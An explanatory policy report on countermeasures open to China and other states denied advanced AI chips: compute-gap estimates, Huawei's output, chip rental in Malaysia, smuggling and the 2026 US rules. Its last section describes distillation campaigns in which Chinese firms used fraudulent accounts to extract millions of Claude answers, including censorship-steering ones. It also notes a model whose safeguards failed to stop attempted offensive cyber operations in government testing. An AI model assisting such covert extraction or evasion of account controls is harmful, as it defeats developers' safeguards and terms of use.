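# Countermeasures open to states cut off from advanced AI computing power

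## What is being denied, and how large the gap is

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time officials have refused these licences by default. Such laws are export controls, which require companies to get official permission before sending listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers. These controls restrict compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. China is the main compute-denied state, meaning a state that export controls bar from buying the most advanced AI chips freely. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also compute-denied, under older and broader American trade restrictions.

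A state cut off from advanced computing power can try to build an equal stock of chips itself, as China is doing. It can also use asymmetric countermeasures, which offset the missing compute by other means. Chinese companies have rented American chips in third countries and used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other possibilities are theft, recruitment, free models, mineral controls, international rules and threats to data centres. The other side consists of the leading developers, the companies with the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

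### Why chips matter twice

Developers need compute first for training. A model is a vast set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The best models take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

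The second need is inference, running the finished model to get answers. One copy needs only a few chips, and the weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A chip shortage therefore makes it hard to create a strong model but does much less to stop someone from running a copy. It does limit serving millions of customers, letting a model reason at length, and having it run experiments for researchers, because these uses need much more compute.

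RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, argues that export controls constrain a whole AI ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A company short of chips can gather what it has for one big run, but that leaves fewer for serving customers, running experiments that fail and designing the next model. An impressive Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, though it does show that they set no hard limit on model quality.

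### The controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the controls, began to require licences to export chips to China if they exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, exceeded both. The bureau also restricted the machinery for making advanced chips, so that China could not buy the tools and produce its own. Chips already in China stayed there. High-Flyer, the trading firm behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

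Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that kept most of the processing speed but had slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023 the bureau brought these chips under the controls by replacing the test on links with tests of total performance and performance relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which was too slow to be attractive for training but well suited to inference. In the RAND piece, Heim complains that officials had warnings about such chips and took months to act.

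In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework capped chip exports to most of the world, including many allies. It also required licences, for the first time, to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a buyer who receives the weights avoids the larger requirement. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, including the control on weights, in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

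The next change loosened the chip controls themselves. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful version of the H100. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A summary by the law firm Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), notes that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and that the presumption of denial still applies to chips that reach China from a third country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

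Then in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished models. It directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to the hacking ability of the most advanced model, a preview of which had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own.

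*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the order withdrawing the models to 12 June and their return to 1 July. The order was an odd measure against China, because most of the users it cut off were Americans or allies. But it showed that the US government can withdraw a model from foreign customers within days, which the abandoned 2025 framework had left unsettled, and that doing so hurts the developer as well as the customers. In November 2026 the bureau returned to hardware with a rule on the American chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

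### One site against another

Nobody publishes a reliable count of the chips in Chinese data centres, so estimates start from indirect evidence. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite photographs of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. It estimates how much heat the cooling units on each building could remove, and from that how much power the servers inside could draw. If Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, the three buildings now running would hold roughly 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

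Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100. A 910C is about 0.76 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are about 2.5 each. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

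A training run that takes 30 days on the whole of Colossus 2 would take about 430 days (30 ÷ 0.07), or 14 months, with 7% of that capacity. The run would take about 250 days if Horinger's true capacity is at the top of the confidence interval, and about 960 days if it is at the bottom.

The calculation assumes that both sites get equally useful work out of each unit of capacity, which overstates Huawei's performance if its software is less mature. It also compares single sites. A Chinese company could spread its work over several campuses, and Cottier and Bye think that two others, at Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu, probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. American developers have many more sites too. No company would spend 430 days on a training run. It would train a smaller model instead, which is the usual effect of a compute shortage.

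Horinger is growing, though slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's data sheet on the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

### One country against another

The national gap is smaller than the gap between the two sites. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located, and puts the ratio at about six or seven to one. Dan Wang also puts it at roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In January 2026, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models said that American labs had ten to a hundred times more compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). But he was describing individual labs, and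 a manager who is short of chips has reasons to emphasize the shortage, so six or seven is the better figure for the two countries as a whole.

The equipment inside its data centres holds China back, not electricity or buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of data centres of every kind at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of a little over two to one. The equipment accounts for the rest of the gap in computing power.

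The denial is partial, and Rhodium Group's forecasts show how much of China's present compute depends on American chips. If the US government strictly enforced its limits on remote rental, stopped smuggling and took back the H200 licences, the ratio in 2027 would be twelve to one instead of six to one, so about half of the compute that Chinese firms can expect that year would come through those three channels. Smuggling alone may be large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power of the servers now running at Horinger. Part of their evidence comes from public trade data. China records 75 times more server imports of Taiwanese origin, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Those figures include unrestricted servers, and Nanos and colleagues infer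 the AI share from the high price per unit, so it is more certain that restricted chips are reaching China than how many are.

The leading developers have six or seven times the compute, but Wang estimates that their models are only six to nine months ahead of those of Chinese companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall nine months behind as the US tightens its restrictions. One reason the lead is so short is that training methods keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a site with one-fourteenth of a larger site's capacity could repeat the larger site's 30-day run, in 30 days of its own, after about two years and five months. At the fastest, it could do so after less than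 eight months. The larger site will also have advanced by then, so the smaller one stays behind, but by months rather than in proportion to the hardware gap.

That arithmetic holds only if the follower learns the better methods. Some appear in published papers. Others exist only in employees' heads or on a company's servers, or leave traces in a model's answers, which is why so many asymmetric countermeasures aim to acquire this knowledge.

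### Huawei and the symmetric response

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend line is the main domestic substitute for Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, the 910Cs add up to about 690,000, roughly three fifths of what Colossus 2 alone now has. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad for that reason. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, using optical links in clusters of up to 15,488 chips.

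Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, but all are low. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each and finds that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank that favours strict controls, cites 1% to 2% of American production in 2026. That figure comes from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, and compares Huawei with all American production, so some difference from Epoch AI's estimate is to be expected.

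Memory is the immediate obstacle. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and the controls restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI's full report on Huawei's plans estimates Nvidia's advantage in usable memory of this kind at 73 to 1 in 2026, falling to 11 to 1 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same two years, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost three times Huawei's figure to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

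The largest unknown in the forecasts is whether that changes by 2030. With strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects a national gap of 17 to 1 in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, and 5 to 1 if it grows well. For at least the next two or three years, China cannot replace the missing chips one for one, so Chinese companies that want to stay close have to find compute or knowledge elsewhere.

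### What a countermeasure can change for the leading developers

The most obvious effect is a shorter lead. A lead gives developers and governments time. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* gives the example of cyber defence, where a lead of months leaves time to repair software before others have an equally capable hacking model. A lead also lets developers and governments slow down. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it attributes to Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls, that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows at the same time. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one with democracies far ahead and one with China close to the frontier, and called for tighter controls to secure the first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that outcome because the controls hold back its competitors.

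A lead of a few months could matter enormously if AI systems soon build their own successors and the first company to reach that point gains a decisive advantage, but whether this will happen is disputed. If the effects of AI arrive gradually, a small lead matters less. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tight controls mainly push China to become self-reliant.

A countermeasure can also give strong capability to people or organisations with weaker safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. This can happen even if the lead does not shrink. A model a year behind the best can still be dangerous, and a developer who publishes its weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify, cannot withdraw it. The British and American government testing institutes examined one such Chinese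 model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models for the same exercise, so the result does not show which side's safeguards are stronger.

A rival close behind may push developers to release faster, with less testing, though the evidence for this is mostly reasoning about incentives. The Institute for Progress argues that American developers who spent enough on security to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind, and it describes these developers as racing each other. Any particular hurried release is hard to blame on China because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be competing anyway.

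Direct harm to staff, systems or sites is easier to observe. A thief can take trade secrets or model weights, a foreign government can put pressure on an employee, and a missile can hit a data centre. An attack that delays the leading developers narrows their lead even if it doesn't improve the attacker's own models. Defending against such attacks also takes money and time, which adds to the pressure to hurry.

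Finally, a countermeasure can create new political or market limits. Free models may take customers whose payments fund the next training run. Mineral controls can raise the price of hardware, and international rules written by others can shut a company out of a market. Some limits come from the developers' own government. Rhodium Group expects American policy to stay muddled between loosening and strict enforcement, partly because of fear of Chinese retaliation. The June 2026 order, which Commerce officials issued over the dangers of the models themselves, took Anthropic's two best products off the market for almost three weeks.

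## Renting American chips abroad: Alibaba in Malaysia and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that cannot import the best American chips can rent them in another country. The customer sends its data and programs over a network to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, trains a model there and copies the finished weights home, while the chips stay outside China. American law allowed this for years, and the practice grew into a business worth billions of dollars before the US government restricted it in November 2026.

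The best-documented case involves a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company that develops the Qwen models.

### Alibaba, Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

On 18 November 2026 the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor site built by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. Five people told the newspaper about the Johor site, and two explained how such deals worked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. Alibaba would commit to being a customer. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money to buy Nvidia chips, which it put in data centres run by other companies. Alibaba and its own customers then used the chips remotely.

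The Times relied on unnamed people, but Megaspeed's records support the financial side of their account. Reuters reviewed 110 of the company's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling US$13.3 billion (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). Alibaba appears in the records through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. The total overstates the trade because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping entries. Stanciuc puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at more than US$4 billion.

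The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, which show two matches between Alibaba's orders and Speedmatrix's purchases. Apex signed a US$445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips for US$547 million. Apex also appears in a US$1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). That is exactly 249 times 180 petaflops, the speed of one Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision, and Speedmatrix ordered 249 Blackwell modules for US$804 million in July 2025. Two matches this exact are unlikely to be coincidence, so Speedmatrix probably bought these machines to fill Alibaba's orders.

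The largest entry is a refundable deposit of US$2.12 billion from Apex for 615 systems. That is about US$3.4 million per system, close to what Speedmatrix paid for each Blackwell module, so these were probably 72-chip racks too. If so, the entry covers about 44,000 chips, or 110,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's entire Horinger campus. But the records do not show hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish which transactions the companies completed, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary export licences.

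Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws, including export controls. Nvidia says it follows the export rules and is cooperating with congressional investigations. Alibaba called the Times report groundless. The newspaper had also described Alibaba's role in founding Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with ties to the Chinese military, but said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips served the lab.

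US officials say Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, is a Chinese intelligence asset. Press reports of a relationship between her and Jensen Huang led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and he returned 11 days later. China calls the accusations against her a smear, and Reuters could not verify them. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

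### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had faced similar questions in June 2025, when its government said it was checking a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). The report did not describe any chips going to China.

Malaysia's government moved faster in 2026. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist, citing the risk that advanced equipment would go to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputed the decision and said Apex had never diverted chips. The next day Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). On 3 December Malaysiakini's *Data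 centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne Data Centers had ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which is also on the blacklist.

Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one DayOne campus in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times as many as Horinger. Epoch AI does not know who owns those chips, so its estimate doesn't show how much of the campus served Chinese customers.

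### Why renting was lawful

The controls apply when someone sends an item such as a chip abroad, or later transfers it between foreign owners. A customer in China who logs in to a computer in Malaysia receives the results of its calculations but not the chip. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The October 2022 controls left the opinion in place.

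Since November 2023, the bureau has required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are delivered (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). So Alibaba could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data centres in Malaysia, but a company without a Chinese parent could buy them, install them there and rent them to Alibaba.

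Whether Megaspeed stayed within the law therefore depends partly on whose purchases these were. AsiaOne notes that the 2023 rules were also meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquired on behalf of Chinese firms. A company that buys machines and then looks for customers is plainly acting for itself, but one whose customer pays billions of dollars in advance for a specified number of racks looks more like a purchasing agent. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex made about US$4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, followed the financing through company units in Singapore and Malaysia. However, large deposits are normal when a supplier has to buy expensive equipment for one customer, and advance payment does not by itself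 transfer ownership.

Enforcement had also become uncertain in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce its predecessor's worldwide framework. Some sellers could read this as also suspending the rule on Chinese-owned buyers abroad. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that the rule remained fully in force. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the intervening year as an opening that the Commerce Department itself created, and says it is unclear how many chips companies exported in that time. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

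### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule came during the Nvidia scandal, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response. But officials had already been working on it for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it might help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Oddly, the department's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

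The central provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates chips, but it now takes account of who will use them. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bureau will review applications case by case.

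Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The newest Blackwell chips score about 40,000, so the limit is 300 of them, or a little over four racks. Speedmatrix's 249 racks would exceed it about 60 times over. The threshold is far below what training the best models requires, so it rules out unlicensed frontier training at any single site. Networked sites that share work as a single unit count together.

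The rule covers changes in use after the original export, so a data centre cannot avoid the requirement by acquiring chips for an American customer and later switching them to a Chinese one. It also applies to chips already serving Chinese customers. Data centres that provided significant volumes before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The bureau says these countries present a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert the chips. It exempts companies with American headquarters if the seller files reports, so an American cloud company can build in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one. The bureau also says it may impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion,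 which helps to explain how quickly Malaysia acted.

The rule leaves several things open:

- **Licences.** Case-by-case review lets the government approve Chinese customers, and the rule does not say how many it intends to approve. In January 2026 the bureau had already shown one way of permitting sales with conditions, when Bureau of Industry and Security officials made screening against unauthorised remote access a condition of H200 licences.
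- **Recommendation systems.** The requirement does not apply to commercial systems that suggest products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Alibaba runs some of the world's largest online shops. The same kinds of chips can run a recommendation system or train a language model, so the exemption is only as good as the data centre's ability to check what its customer is doing.
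- **Existing services.** Operators who miss the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions", a phrase that leaves the size of the penalty to the bureau.
- **Chips that never leave the United States.** The new requirement is attached to exports and to transfers abroad. Wiley Rein's reading is that the rule greatly narrows the old opinion on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States therefore appears to remain outside the new licensing requirement.
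- **The past.** The bureau's text makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and operators who relied on the old opinion have reason to worry about them.

The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the text afterwards.

### Early effects

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually has six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may also delay its next flagship model because of the rule.

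If Moonshot releases a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model will be six months old on average instead of three. Assuming each new model still trails the best American one by as much on release day as it does now, the average gap grows by three months, and the gap just before a new release grows by six. That is a substantial change, since Dan Wang estimates the whole Chinese lag at six to nine months.

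Moonshot's expectation deserves some caution because it describes a complete loss of overseas compute, which the rule makes possible but does not require. It also comes from unnamed people, and while the rule is open for comment, Chinese companies have an interest in showing that it hurts them. But a company that hopes to raise money or keep customers also has reasons to play down the damage. Data centres have until February to obtain licences, so any change in release dates will only become visible during 2027.

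Asian data centres are already sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, the Business Times reports. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, fell 7%, from US$7.72 an hour at the end of October to US$7.19 in the following weeks. That is a small fall for a market that may lose some of its largest customers, which suggests that others are ready to rent the capacity. If American developers do so, the rule will increase their computing power as well as reducing their rivals'.

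### Smuggled chips

Renting and smuggling both get around the controls, but a landlord or a government can cut off access to rented chips. Once chips have been smuggled into China, American rules can't stop their use. The two trades may overlap. Two people told the New York Times that chips meant for data centres like those Megaspeed used sometimes ended up in China, and Bloomberg found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

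American court records confirm smuggling, but on a smaller scale than most estimates. In the largest case to end in a guilty plea in 2025, a Texas company and its owner admitted illegal exports, and the Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least US$160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That sum would buy about 5,000 chips at the price Speedmatrix recorded for its H200 servers, which normally hold eight chips each. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments that included 400 of the older A100s.

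A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. They allege that the defendants helped sell about US$2.5 billion of servers through a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least US$510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

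Estimates of the total vary widely because the chips are hidden. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues estimate more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, equivalent to roughly a million H100s at about 1.3 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server's power. Their figure is higher partly because it covers all the chips accumulated so far, including those from 2025 and 2026. Prosecutions give a low minimum, since they cover only the people whom investigators caught.

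### The lead and the question of dependence

Renting narrowed the gap with the leading developers by giving Chinese companies racks of the same chips their American rivals used, in quantities Huawei could not yet match. The public record does not show by how many months the gap narrowed, because neither Alibaba nor Moonshot publishes how much of its training took place abroad. The best available clue is Moonshot's own forecast, which suggests a few months rather than a year.

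Some of that help is permanent. The owner of a model trained in Johor can copy the weights to China and keep using them after the lease ends, along with the lessons from the experiments that produced the model. The November rule can slow the next generation of Chinese models but cannot take away those already trained.

The main argument against the rule is that renting kept Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Their engineers wrote software for Nvidia's chips, their money went to Nvidia and its partners, and the chips were in countries that Washington could influence. Firms that could rent good chips also had less reason to buy Huawei's and help Huawei improve them. By this reasoning, a ban gives up influence over China's AI industry in exchange for a delay of some months, and Jensen Huang's warning that tight controls push China towards self-reliance applies to rentals as much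 as to sales.

The argument is right that dependence gave the United States leverage over Chinese developers. With the rule, Washington could threaten Moonshot's release schedule only because Moonshot trained abroad. But dependence does not seem to have stopped the search for substitutes. Alibaba opened its sixth Malaysian data centre while betting on replacements for foreign AI chips, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), a Russian trade report. Lost rentals also cannot increase Huawei's sales much soon, because Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make and lacks the memory to make many more. The effect on Chinese investment could be larger after 2028, when memory production should be less of a constraint.

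The bureau could keep some of the dependence by granting case-by-case licences that let Chinese companies go on renting a limited amount of computing power, under conditions it can tighten later. It will have to decide whether it wants that when it reviews the applications that data centres must file before 17 February.

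## Training on American models' answers: the 2026 distillation campaigns

Besides renting American chips, a Chinese developer can use what those chips have produced, through distillation. It sends questions to an American model, keeps the answers and trains its own model on them, so part of the computing happens in the American company's data centres. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale and without permission, and the US government made similar accusations.

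### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce those answers. If *x* is a question and *y* the teacher's answer, training reduces the sum of −log p(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs, where p is the probability the student assigns to that answer. A developer that owns the teacher can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher chose, so each answer carries less information and the outsider needs many more of them.

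Distillation saves compute mainly in the later part of training, after a model has learned to predict text. Developers then teach it to reason and carry out long tasks, often by letting it try each problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Every attempt uses compute, and early ones often fail. A strong teacher model's worked solution gives the student a successful example immediately. The teacher can also write new problems and grade the student's work, which would otherwise take more staff or chips.

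Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic uses the term illicit distillation for covert, industrial-scale copying of another company's model without permission. It does not sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the companies it accuses would have broken its rules just by using Claude.

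### Anthropic's disclosures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. All three companies targeted the abilities that set Claude apart from other models, such as writing software and using other programs to complete a task. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

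The next accusation came on 10 June, when Anthropic wrote to the senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. eWeek reported on the letter in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and calls this the largest such campaign Anthropic has measured. The campaign peaked at almost 3 million requests a day. The report's counts for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges.

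| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
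| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The figures cover periods too different for a ranking. In July, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had reported for the company in February. If the two Alibaba figures count the same thing, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba would then have sped up after Anthropic complained to the senators. But Anthropic may also have traced more existing accounts to Alibaba over the summer, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

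The September report covers a seventh company, SenseTime, without giving a count. SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. Anthropic can count requests that reach its own servers but has no comparable way to track transcripts sold second-hand. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns.

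### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. The grounds it gave in February were network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. It's hard to see how an innocent company would match on several of these different kinds of evidence at once.

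The records are on Anthropic's servers, so academics, journalists and the accused companies cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic's industry partners can check the part that overlaps with their own logs, and government agencies may have seen more.

The total is probably more reliable than each company's share of it. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it tied to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the split depends on how it divided shared traffic. The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much a company learned. Most of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.AI over ten days in June served to clean up material Z.AI had already collected.

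Outsiders can examine the finished models instead. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked several Chinese models about their identity and scored how readily each one's answers revealed a foreign origin. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, treats this as evidence that American models helped to train the Chinese ones. It is suggestive, but a model can also pick up such phrases from the large amount of American chatbot text on the internet, without deliberate distillation.

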